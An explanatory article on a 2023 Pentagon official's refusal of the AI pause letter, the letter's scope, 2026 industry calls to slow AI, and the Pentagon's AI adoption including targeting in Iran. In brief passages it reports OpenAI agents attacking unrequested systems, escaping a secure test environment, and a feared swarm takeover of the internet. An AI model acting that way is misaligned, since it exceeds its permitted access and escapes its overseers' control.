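# John Sherman's 2023 statement that the Pentagon would not pause its pursuit of AI

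## What Sherman said, and when

On May 24, 2023, John Sherman, then chief information officer (CIO) of the US Department of Defense, rejected calls for a six-month pause in AI development. He was speaking in St. Louis at the GEOINT Symposium, a conference for people who produce intelligence from maps and satellite images. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had called for the pause two months earlier in an open letter whose signatories included Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Sherman argued that China and Russia would not stop, so a pause could give them the lead.

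Colin Demarest, a reporter at the trade outlet C4ISRNET, reported the remark the next day in *Pentagon won’t pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says* (2023). Sherman said that "some have advocated for taking a knee for six months" and answered, "No. Not at the Department of Defense, not the intelligence community."

In American football, a quarterback takes a knee by kneeling with the ball, which ends the play and gives up any chance to gain ground. Soldiers use the same phrase for a short rest, and Sherman, a former Army officer, could have meant either. Football teams mostly take a knee when they are ahead and want the clock to run out. The football comparison fails on the point Sherman cared about, because an AI race has no clock and the other side can keep going.

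### The technology in spring 2023

The dispute concerned generative AI, which produces text, images, code or other media on request. Most people had first encountered it only a few months before. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone with a web browser could ask for an essay or working code and often get something usable. Microsoft's Bing AI and Google's Bard followed within months.

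Each of these chatbots relies on a model, which is a very large set of numbers that a computer uses to predict what words should come next. A training run produces these numbers. During the run, many specialized chips process an enormous body of text, often for weeks or months, and adjust the numbers slightly to improve the predictions. The size of the run, counted in arithmetic operations, is a rough guide to how powerful the finished model will be. Larger runs also cost more, so only a few companies could afford the largest ones. Using the finished model is a separate step, and each use costs a tiny fraction of what the training did.

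A frontier model is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time. In spring 2023 that meant above all GPT-4, which OpenAI released on March 14. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored around the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored around the bottom tenth. After ChatGPT had made the demand for such systems clear, GPT-4 showed how fast they were improving. The open letter (the pause letter, from here on) appeared about a week after GPT-4's release and called for a halt of at least six months in training anything more powerful than GPT-4.

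### Baltimore, May 3

Sherman told the St. Louis audience that he had made the point "in other venues". One was TechNet Cyber, a conference in Baltimore three weeks earlier. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CIO and CDAO* (2023) has the fullest account of his remarks there. Sherman referred to a six-month pause, "which I personally don't advocate towards," he said, "because if we stop, guess who's not going to stop: potential adversaries overseas." Nextgov's *Pentagon CIO warns against pause in AI development* (2023) words the sentence slightly differently, but the meaning is the same and it also includes "personally".

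The Baltimore version was also more guarded. Sherman repeated that he was not advocating any sort of pause, "but let's be smart about how we come at this." For decisions with real consequences, he wanted officials to think differently and "not just drink the Kool-Aid." Nextgov reports that he also called for better data management and cybersecurity to allow proper oversight of the technology. In a more enthusiastic passage reported by DefenseScoop, Sherman asked people to be mindful but called the progress real and said "we need to lean into it." He seems to have seen no conflict between moving ahead and being careful.

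Nextgov also reports, in paraphrase, that Sherman thought a global halt would be virtually impossible to carry out. This is separate from the argument about adversaries, which is that the United States would lose ground if it stopped and China did not. Someone who wanted every country to stop together could accept that argument without changing their mind, because it is only an objection to stopping alone. Only the claim that a global halt cannot work addresses that position. Neither outlet records any evidence Sherman offered for this claim, and the published accounts of the St. Louis speech do not include it.

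Craig Martell, the department's first permanent chief digital and AI officer (CDAO), who led its main AI office, also opposed a pause in a separate keynote that day. DefenseScoop reported that he spoke of "the absolute pressure to maintain leadership in this domain" and predicted that a six-month stop would forfeit that leadership. He tied this to "the fight tonight", the military's need to be ready now. He wanted the Pentagon to invest at the same time in a longer-term effort to bring philosophers, ethicists and technologists together to work out how and when to use the technology. But he also told the audience that generative AI scared him to death, chiefly because people might trust it too much.

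The rest of the administration was not calling for a halt. On May 4, the day after the two men spoke, Vice President Kamala Harris met with the heads of four technology companies at the White House to discuss the risks of AI. Nextgov lists three measures that accompanied the meeting, none of which was a pause: $140 million for seven AI research institutes, a commitment by leading AI firms to support independent testing of their systems, and guidance being prepared on the government's own use of AI.

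### From a personal view to a headline

By May 24, Sherman had dropped the word "personally" and was speaking for both the department and the intelligence community. He also named the rivals he had left vague in Baltimore. According to Trajectory Magazine's *DoD CIO Outlines Plans to Safeguard Data Amidst Conflict*, an account from the symposium's organizer, he said the People's Republic of China and Russia were "not going to take a knee."

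Sherman had little standing to speak for the intelligence community in 2023. He had been its CIO for three years but had left for the Pentagon in 2021. At least one serving intelligence official agreed with his conclusion, but for a quite different reason. Defense Daily's *Despite Advances In AI Technology, It’s Still Not ‘Good Enough’* (2023) reports that an official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, also in St. Louis, saw no need for a pause because the technology was "not good enough" yet and would improve as it matured. That is close to saying there was little to fear so far, whereas Sherman's argument would apply even to a technology that was already dangerous, provided that rivals were going to build it anyway.

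Sherman made the remark behind Demarest's headline, that the Pentagon would not pause its "pursuit of AI", in a conference speech. Neither Demarest nor Trajectory Magazine reports a new AI policy, an order or a budget behind it, although the headline could easily be mistaken for news of a decision. AI was the last of six topics that the magazine covers, after network security, encryption that can withstand quantum computers, cloud computing, access to data in combat, and satellites. Sherman had plans to announce or repeat on some of these. For instance, he said that by 2027 the department would put in place "zero trust", an approach to security that assumes an intruder is already inside the network. He stated a position on AI but attached no deadline or program to it.

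The speech as a whole explains Sherman's position. Much of it was about a possible war with China, which he called "neither inevitable nor desirable". He said the aim was for the leadership in Beijing to wake up every morning and say "Not today". He closed by urging the audience to move fast and be restless. To a speaker with that aim, a voluntary six-month pause looks like a gap in deterrence, whatever its effect on safety.

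The scope of Sherman's refusal is slightly less clear than the headline suggests. Demarest's opening sentence attributes to Sherman the view that neither the US public sector nor the private sector can afford to pause, but the quoted "No" covers only the department and the intelligence community. The broader reading is probably right, since Sherman had argued in Baltimore against a pause that "we" might make, in response to a proposal about the whole industry. But the claim about private companies, which were doing the training, rests on Demarest's paraphrase.

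### The date, and the CIOs since

Some later references wrongly date the statement to June 2026, probably because the Defense News page with Demarest's article of May 25, 2023, showed links to June 2026 features that month. Sherman had left his post as Pentagon CIO long before then. *Sherman, Pentagon's tech leader, to leave post for Texas A&M* (O'Reilly, 2024) reported his coming departure on June 6, 2024. Leslie Beavers was acting CIO by July 10, according to *Beavers takes reins from Sherman as acting DOD information officer* (Weisner, 2024), and Kirsten Davies was CIO when Graham interviewed her in July 2026 for *'Shifting gears away from being just a policy shop'* (Graham, 2026).

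Katie Arrington, the department's chief information security officer, performed the duties of CIO between Beavers and Davies. Davies was sworn in on December 23, 2025, and became the first permanent CIO of President Trump's second term (Nextgov, *Kirsten Davies sworn in as Pentagon CIO*, 2026). In November 2026 she also became acting national cyber director, the president's adviser on cybersecurity. *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership* (Matishak, 2026) still describes her as the Pentagon's CIO.

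### What the two officials controlled

The CIO is the defense secretary's senior adviser on information technology, and the job mostly concerns infrastructure. *About DoW CIO*, from the Department of War (the Trump administration's second name for the Defense Department), lists communications, radio spectrum, network policy, information systems, cybersecurity, and policy on navigation and timing. It does not list AI as a separate responsibility.

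That division goes back to February 2022, when the department set up the CDAO's office. The deputy secretary's memo that month, *Role Clarity for the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (Department of Defense, 2022), left the CIO in charge of "core infrastructure, including cybersecurity, cloud, transport, and networks." The new office combined four older ones: the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Defense Digital Service, the chief data officer, and Advana, which handled data analytics. Sherman ran it as acting CDAO in 2022, before Martell arrived from the ride-hailing company Lyft, where he had led machine learning. Martell was running the office when Sherman rejected the pause.

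The CIO did have power over spending. In *Defense in a Digital Era*, Sherman (2023) told Congress that his office issued guidance each year on where the armed services and defense agencies should invest in information technology and cybersecurity, then assessed their proposed budgets against it. He said at the hearing that this let him "hold services' and others' feet to the fire" (House Armed Services Committee, *Defense in a Digital Era*, 2024, full record). He had also brought in a large cloud-computing contract with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle after the department canceled an earlier attempt. Controversy over that attempt was under way when Sherman became CIO in December 2021, according to DefenseScoop's *From Building 213 to the Pentagon* (2024).

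The two jobs overlapped in cloud computing. Martell told the same hearing that the AI work depended on storage, security and computing supplied by Sherman's office. His own first priority was the quality of the department's data. He expected commercial companies to deliver the best AI products and the department to do the supporting work, such as labeling the data used to train a model what to look for on a battlefield.

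In August 2025 the deputy secretary moved the AI office under the under secretary for research and engineering to speed up the adoption of AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). Cameron Stanley became CDAO in January 2026, and in March GovCon Wire's *War Dept Shifting From AI Strategic Enablement to Delivery Focus, Says CDAO* (2026) reported his plan to get key AI capabilities to the troops as fast as possible.

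In 2023, Sherman and Martell could influence what the department bought, connected to its networks and used, but neither could start or stop a training run at OpenAI or Google.

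## What the proposed pause would have stopped

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on "all AI labs", in practice companies like OpenAI and Google, to immediately stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The proposed pause covered very little else.

### The letter's terms

The letter called for AI labs to pause, on the condition that the pause be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors." If the labs could not arrange this quickly, governments were to "step in and institute a moratorium." A government official had good reason to respond to the call for a moratorium, but a CIO could not grant or refuse one, because a binding halt on private companies would have needed the president or Congress.

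The letter does not name the key actors or specify whether they include Chinese labs, which was Sherman's concern. It also does not explain how anyone would verify a pause. It lists "oversight and tracking" of large pools of computing power among the things policymakers should build, so the means of checking the pause might well have arrived after it began. Until then, outsiders would have relied mostly on the companies' word.

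The length of the pause is also less definite than "six-month pause" suggests. The letter calls for "at least" six months. It also says that developers should build powerful AI systems only once "we are confident that their effects will be positive," and that new safety protocols should make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt." Nobody could say when those conditions would be met. The Future of Life Institute's follow-up, *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), drops "at least" but acknowledges that the governance work the letter called for would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months." Sherman spoke of six months, so he may have understated how long a pause the letter's reasoning required.

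The letter proposed that AI labs and independent experts use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Akhil (2023), in the Institute's monthly bulletin, *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, wanted time for a longer list of tasks: thinking up new governing institutions, monitoring hardware better, learning to audit the most advanced algorithms and designing safety standards.

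### How narrow the pause was

The letter called for a much narrower pause than the one Sherman refused. It states that its call "does not mean a pause on AI development in general." The FAQ, which the Institute published on March 31, 2023, adds that people could keep using systems already on the market, and that the call addressed "a very small pool of actors" able to train such large models. The FAQ gives only the Institute's view. Most signatories did not help draft the letter and first saw it when the Institute asked them to sign, so some may have had a broader or narrower pause in mind.

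News reports described the pause more loosely than the letter did. Fortune (2023) described a "six-month moratorium on the development of advanced A.I. systems," which a reader could easily take to include a great deal of military software. The phrase "taking a knee" fits this broader description better than it fits the letter.

The pause would have applied to training systems "more powerful than GPT-4," but a model's power is hard to judge before it exists. The Future of Life Institute suggested using the total computation that goes into a run, so that a pause could apply to "training runs exceeding some threshold." This is workable, but OpenAI had not published the figure for GPT-4, so someone would have had to choose a threshold without it. Akhil complained that OpenAI's technical report left out such details.

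President Biden's executive order of October 2023 did set a threshold, requiring companies to report training runs above 10^26 arithmetic operations, well above most outside estimates for GPT-4. The order did not stop any training, and President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, as PPC Land recounts. But it shows that officials could turn the FAQ's idea into a rule within months. Keeping a fixed threshold useful is harder. As training methods improve, developers get a more capable model from the same amount of computation, so increasingly powerful systems fall below the threshold.

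### Other things people call a pause

The letter asked for a pause in training, so ChatGPT could have stayed online throughout. Under a halt to deployment, companies could keep training models but not release them. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, asked for something like this in the same week as the letter, when it urged the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection regulator, to stop new GPT releases. A military worried about falling behind might find a halt to deployment easier to accept than a pause in training, because American companies would keep learning how to build better models.

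A permanent ban, unlike a pause, has no planned restart, but the letter's own examples blurred this distinction. It said that society had "hit pause" on other dangerous technologies, and a footnote lists human cloning, heritable changes to human genes, eugenics, and gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Gain-of-function research is a fair example, since the US government suspended funding for some of it from 2014 to 2017, but eugenics has no planned restart. Readers who suspected that the six-month pause would become permanent could find some support in that footnote.

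In a slowdown, training continues at a lower rate, which sounds milder than a pause but is harder to check. An inspector can in principle tell whether a large computing cluster is training a new model. To tell whether a company has slowed down, the inspector needs to know how fast it would otherwise have gone.

A ban on a class of weapons covers systems based on what they do, regardless of their size. A drone that chooses its own targets may run on a model thousands of times smaller than GPT-4, so a weapons ban would cover it but the pause would not. The Institute pursued rules for such weapons separately, through the United Nations and other diplomatic talks. Sherman's "Not at the Department of Defense" would have answered that campaign directly.

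Audit requirements let work continue during an inspection, but they can still lead to a halt if the inspector can refuse approval. The Institute's later proposals included licenses that would let a developer release a powerful system only after proving it safe. A developer that could not do so would in effect face a halt to deployment.

### Four military cases

In 2023 the department might, for example, have been working on a logistics dashboard that collects supply records on one screen and predicts which trucks will soon need parts. The pause proposed in the letter would not have applied to the dashboard's models, because they are small.

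Tests of an aircraft with an AI pilot, probably what many people picture when they hear that the Pentagon will not pause AI, could have continued under the proposed pause. Flight software of this kind typically learns by practicing in a simulator, with a tiny fraction of the computation used to train GPT-4. The letter's phrase "unpredictable black-box models" could describe this software, but the letter uses it to warn about a race to "ever-larger" models. Rules on autonomous weapons might have covered a later, armed version of the aircraft.

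An office chatbot built on an existing model is also outside the pause, since the FAQ exempts systems already on the market. The case is less clear if the department had wanted to fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on, say, military manuals. A fine-tuned GPT-4 might be slightly better than GPT-4 at some tasks, and the letter's wording leaves unclear whether that counts as a more powerful system. A computing threshold would most likely allow it, because fine-tuning usually adds very little computation to the original training run.

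The last case is a new general-purpose model that the department or a contractor trains for military use, on a larger scale than GPT-4. The letter clearly covers this case, because it has no exemption for defense work and "all key actors" would mean little if a government could keep training such models. However, Martell expected the best AI products to come from commercial companies, so of the four cases, this was the one the department was least likely to attempt itself.

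### The supplier problem

That same expectation supports Sherman's position better than his own words did. If the department buys its AI from the companies that would have stopped, a pause would delay the department's AI too, even without an order to the Pentagon. If a company had planned to finish a new model in September 2023 but stopped work for six months, the model would have appeared around March 2024, and the military would also have received it late. On this reading, Sherman was right to treat a pause in the private sector as the department's business. Demarest's paraphrase, that neither sector could afford to stop, suggests that Sherman saw it this way.

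The length of the delay for troops is less certain. Commercial software generally needs security approval before it can run on military networks. If approvals were the bottleneck, part of the six-month pause would have overlapped with the wait for approval. If the department was ready to adopt each new model as it came out, troops would have waited the full six months longer.

The pause's effect would also have depended on what the suppliers were training. In April 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so a pause that ended in September might have had little effect on it. But in May, two weeks before Sherman spoke in St. Louis, Google announced that it was training a model called Gemini. When Google unveiled the finished model in December, it reported that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most standard tests. So the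 pause would probably have interrupted at least one important training run at Google, which already supplied the department as one of the four companies on the cloud contract that Sherman had brought in.

The supplier argument does matter, because a pause would have delayed the next generation of commercial models, even though the department's own projects would have continued. Whether that delay would have given China the lead depended on how far behind Chinese developers were. The FAQ argued that six months was too short for others to catch up.

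### After the six months

When the proposed six months ended, no lab had joined a pause and no government had imposed a moratorium. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) listed more than 30,000 signatures, congressional hearings and emergency White House meetings among the letter's results. Anthony Aguirre, the Institute's executive director, said AI companies admitted a pause might be necessary but were "unable or unwilling to say when or even how" it might happen. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the letter, complained of "a lot of talk, and lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action."

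By then the Institute was putting more weight on regulation. It asked governments to register large concentrations of computing power, audit powerful systems and license their release. Aguirre wanted officials to be able to halt development when it became dangerous, and said that "the steering wheel and brakes don't even exist right now." That is a more modest request than the letter's, since a government could gain the power to halt development without yet using it.

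In October 2025 the Institute backed a much stronger demand. Its Statement on Superintelligence called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence," meaning AI that far outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that the work would be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it. These conditions replaced the six-month limit, and the threshold rose far above GPT-4, which companies had long since passed. Most military AI would be even further outside this prohibition than it was outside the 2023 pause.

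### The companies' turn to a slowdown

In 2026 the call to slow down came from the heads of the companies training the models. On September 12 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly. The leaders of three rival developers agreed within hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Elon Musk, who had signed the 2023 letter and now ran SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right," and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed. A day later Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, described nine hours in which the four biggest labs set aside years of feuds.

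Amodei (2026) still did not support the pause letter. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress." He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. In the first step of his plan, each company gives independent evaluators access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress, with governments' help where the law requires it. Finally, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

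Two developments had persuaded Amodei. The first was that AI was speeding up the development of its own successors. The second was an incident in the summer of 2026 involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

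Amodei also judged in hindsight that the 2023 proposal "made little sense back then." The models of 2023 were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so he thought researchers could have learned little from them about the dangers to come. This is a serious objection to the letter, and it has nothing to do with China. It is stronger against some of the letter's aims than others. Safety research may well have needed stronger models, but a government did not need them to set up a regulator or learn to track large computing clusters, both of which the Future of Life Institute had asked for.

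Pacing was not necessarily a smaller request than a pause. Amodei hoped to gain "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, which is longer than the letter's minimum. He thought coordination could provide that time without giving up the American lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build it first. He and Sherman agreed on that point, more than three years apart, but Amodei still concluded that the leading companies should slow down. In the same essay, he proposed legislation that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself.

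Some people doubted his motives. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused him of arguing for concentrating power in Anthropic. Others wanted more than the companies were offering. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the launch of Team Human, a public movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

### The antitrust suit

Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for chatbot subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California. They allege that the leaders' public statements were part of an illegal deal among competitors, according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their argument that a slower pace would make their subscriptions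 less valuable.

They object to companies slowing down together, which they say would "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability," but not to a company slowing down by itself. If a court accepted that theory, it would also count against the joint pause proposed in the 2023 letter, which was to include "all key actors." The letter's fallback, a government moratorium, would fare better because companies obeying it would not be making a private deal. Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" to cover certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had recently told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would agree to such an exemption.

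In August 2026 OpenAI said it would slow the development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns, and on September 26 Fortune reported that the company was pausing training for a second time after its agents again escaped a secure test environment. These pauses show that a leading developer can stop for safety reasons without waiting for its rivals. But OpenAI acted alone, in response to problems with its own systems, which falls well short of the public, verified, industry-wide stop that the letter called for.

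### The White House accord

President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, which he said would drive the companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy." On September 29, 2026, he published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which prohibits nothing and was signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's AI company. Its name is easily confused with the 2025 statement, where superintelligence means a future AI far beyond human ability. The administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks point out, so the accord covers a much broader subject than the proposed prohibition.

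*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The accord had no deadlines until the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some at a meeting on December 3. One of the task force's vice chairs is Emil Michael, who in 2025 became the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, the post that now oversees its AI office. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company will set up its own safety team and bring in an outside auditor by the end of 2026. By then, each will also announce its plan for introducing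 internal controls, including controls to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by that date. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no binding deadline for finishing their work.

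A company could meet all of these deadlines while training its largest model ever. The 2023 letter also called for outside experts to audit safety work, but it asked the labs to stop training more powerful systems in the meantime.

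## What the Pentagon's pursuit of AI consists of

The "pursuit of AI" in Demarest's headline covers at least four activities. The department researches AI, as in the December 2022 test flights in which AI software flew a modified F-16. It buys AI from companies. Its staff use AI to draft job descriptions, contracts and reports to Congress. Its analysts and commanders use AI in intelligence and combat. When Sherman spoke in 2023, the research was well under way, but hardly anyone in the department used generative AI at work. By September 2026, about half a million people there used it almost every day, and, according to the department, AI had helped its forces strike thousands of targets in Iran.

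### The department's AI in 2023

The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported that the department had at least 685 AI projects as of early 2021. This was the best-known figure for the department's AI work, but it was two years old by the time of Sherman's speech. It was also a poor guide to how much AI the department had, because it left out classified work and counted a small prototype the same as a piece of a major weapons program.

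Martell remarked that "clean data and a dashboard" met most of the demand for AI. For example, an officer who asks for AI to predict which trucks will break down may mainly need all the trucks' repair records in one place.

On August 10, 2023, eleven weeks after the St. Louis speech, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks set up a generative AI task force under Martell's office to work out where the department could use the technology and what could go wrong. By November it had gathered more than 180 possible uses. So when Sherman ruled out a pause, the department had not yet decided how to use generative AI. The task force closed in December 2024. By then, parts of the department had built their own chatbots, including NIPRGPT, which the Air Force Research Laboratory opened to users in June 2024.

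### How a commercial model reaches a military user

A developer trains a model, mostly for civilian customers, and then prepares a version for the government. Military staff cannot paste sensitive documents into the public ChatGPT website, so the developer or a cloud company such as Amazon installs a copy in a data center that meets the department's security rules. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the department's network infrastructure, grades cloud services by "impact level", from level 2, for public and other low-risk information, to level 6, for secret information. *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that both chatbots are available at level 5, which covers sensitive unclassified information.

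An official in the organization that wants the model then signs an "authority to operate", accepting the remaining security risk. Finally, engineers connect the model to the software that people will use, such as a chat window or a map of possible targets.

Classified work happens on separate networks: SIPRNet for secret material, JWICS for top secret, and more restricted systems for the most closely held programs. In June 2026, Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees the AI office, said such work needs a special cloud that is "air-gapped", or physically cut off from other systems (DefenseScoop, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*). Someone has to carry each new version of a model across that gap. The developer can see little of what users ask there, so to limit how the military uses its model, it must rely mostly on the contract and on what it has trained the model to refuse.

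In 2023 security approval often took many months. The department's January 2026 strategy set a goal of getting models into the department within 30 days of their public release. In August an anonymous official told The New York Times that a version of Google's Gemini had arrived within four days (reprinted in full in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, 2026). One fast delivery does not prove that four days is typical, but if it is, a six-month pause would now affect the military for nearly the full six months.

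### The 2025 contracts and the 2026 strategy

The department signed its first large contracts with frontier developers in 2025, with OpenAI in June and with Anthropic, Google and Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI) in July. Each had a ceiling of $200 million, so the department could spend much less. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on records that The Intercept sued to obtain, and describes a close relationship with all four companies.

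The four contracts are worth at most $800 million in total. Frontier labs raised over $120 billion in 2025 alone, according to Stanley's *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), submitted as testimony to a House subcommittee in May. The contracts would be less than 1 percent of that, which limits how much pressure the department can put on a developer by threatening to take its business elsewhere.

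Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the AI Acceleration Strategy on January 9, 2026, and the department released it three days later. Besides setting the 30-day goal, he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts and accepted more risk to move faster. According to a critical commentary in The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, he also merged overlapping innovation offices into one group, but "the budget did not follow."

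Seven "pace-setting projects" carry out the strategy. Swarm Forge develops swarms of semi-autonomous drones. Ender's Foundry builds simulations in which people and machines can practice fighting together and try out new tactics. Agent Network works on AI agents to help commanders plan and manage battles. Open Arsenal is meant to turn intelligence about an enemy's technology into new weapons faster. Project Grant has the least clear purpose. Stanley says that it and Open Arsenal will help move deterrence "from static postures to dynamic pressure", which is too vague to show what the project does. The other two, GenAI.mil and Enterprise Agents, are for office work.

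FPRI (2026), a foreign policy institute in Philadelphia, sees the strategy as resting on a single premise: "the side that learns and fields the fastest wins." On that view, the race is largely about using existing models, which the pause letter would have allowed.

One of the department's plans does involve training AI models. For fiscal 2027 it has asked Congress for nearly $30 billion for AI Arsenal, a program of supercomputers and data centers. Stanley described centers of three sizes. The smallest, using up to 1 megawatt of power, would travel on trucks and ships and keep working without a connection. Regional centers of 10 megawatts or more would fine-tune models, for example to recognize local dialects in intercepted calls. National centers of at least 100 megawatts would let the department "train the largest, most complex foundational AI models" on classified data.

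It is hard to tell how seriously to take that last ambition. Stanley told the same subcommittee that the department should use commercial innovation rather than compete with it. The largest commercial AI data centers also already draw roughly ten times as much power as his minimum for a national center. But if the department did start training frontier models, a pause in training would stop its own work as well as its suppliers'.

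### GenAI.mil and its user numbers

The department opened GenAI.mil, its AI platform for everyday work, on December 9, 2025. Staff saw a pop-up on their computers that read "I want YOU to use AI", which some did not expect. At first the platform offered only Gemini. It added ChatGPT and Grok on August 31, 2026.

Officials have described the platform's growth with numbers that measure different things. Their baseline of 80,000 users counts everyone in the department who used any generative AI before GenAI.mil existed. Michael dated that figure to December 2025. Harper (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* that James Mazol, his deputy, dated it to the start of President Trump's second term, eleven months earlier.

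In May 2026 Stanley said the platform had over 1.2 million users, but did not say over what period. In June Michael said that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day". That was almost certainly the number who had ever tried it, because in September Mazol gave that total as 1.7 million and said that only about half a million used it nearly every day.

*GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) attributes this latest figure to the Pentagon's top AI officer. It conflicts with the total of 1.7 million that Mazol gave only a day or so before Graham's report, since the number of users in one week cannot exceed the number who have ever used the platform. Mazol's figure was probably out of date. The department had already used it on August 31, when it announced the arrival of ChatGPT and Grok, which may well have drawn in many new users. The daily figure is a better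 guide to how far AI has entered ordinary work, and it comes to about one person in six in a workforce of 3 million.

Michael gave the example of a yearly report to Congress that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time. With AI, he said, someone could load in the papers and have a draft in five hours. But *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official who paid for Claude at home and could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official could not connect GenAI.mil to an inbox or build agents with it, although the department says its staff have built more than 100,000 agents on the platform. Many of those may be little more than chatbots with saved instructions.

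Stanley worries that the department lacks the computing power to run all the AI it is adopting. "AI is getting put into everything. That scares me," he said in September. He wants staff to use smaller models where they are good enough. So the department may have to ration AI for reasons unrelated to safety.

### Maven and the Iran operation

The department's best-known AI system for intelligence and combat is Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which started in 2017 with the narrow aim of helping intelligence analysts who were spending sixteen-hour days watching drone video for rare signs of a threat. Engineers trained image-recognition models to scan the video and alert analysts to anything of interest. Google, the main contractor, left in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested. The data-analysis company Palantir took over, as *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*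 (Toh and Mullins, 2026) recounts.

Maven now gathers data from drones, satellites, intercepted signals and commercial data brokers and shows it on a shared map. Image-recognition models mark objects that could be missile launchers, for example, while language models summarize reports and answer questions about them. A user who thinks an object is worth striking can refer it to the people who check it, match it with a weapon and approve or reject the strike. Stanley said analysts had previously been "swiveling between eight disconnected screens."

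Stanley told Congress that Maven and a companion data platform had enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets in Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. "Enabled" could cover any strike for which someone used either system at some stage, so the figure does not show that AI picked 13,000 targets. He also said the systems had cut targeting times "from days into seconds", and elsewhere in the statement that coordinating targeting across the region had gone "from weeks to hours". These may be different steps in the process, but he defined neither. He was asking Congress to support his programs at the time.

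Accounts differ on the AI's role in choosing targets. McNamee, in Capital Brief, relays a Washington Post report that Maven, with Claude built into it, provided real-time targeting and ranked targets by priority. The New York Times also described Maven as suggesting targets for airstrikes. But Michael said in June that people draw up the target lists "independent of AI", and that AI helps decide when to hit a target that someone else has selected. All these accounts could be right if planners prepared the main lists by hand and Maven helped with targets that turned up later. Michael had an obvious reason to play down the AI's role, though, and the Post's sources were anonymous.

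Stanley counted over 50,000 Maven users in May, and DefenseScoop reported more than 100,000 in September. In 2023, Martell feared that people would trust generative AI too much. By 2026, trusting it too much could affect an airstrike.

### The dispute with Anthropic

In 2026, during a war, the department tried to stop using Anthropic, one of its main AI suppliers. Anthropic's Claude had become, through Palantir and Amazon, the first frontier model on classified networks (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). Until the break with Anthropic, Claude was also the only AI service the Pentagon allowed for classified work (heise online, *Pentagon begins replacing Anthropic, OpenAI AI services ready*).

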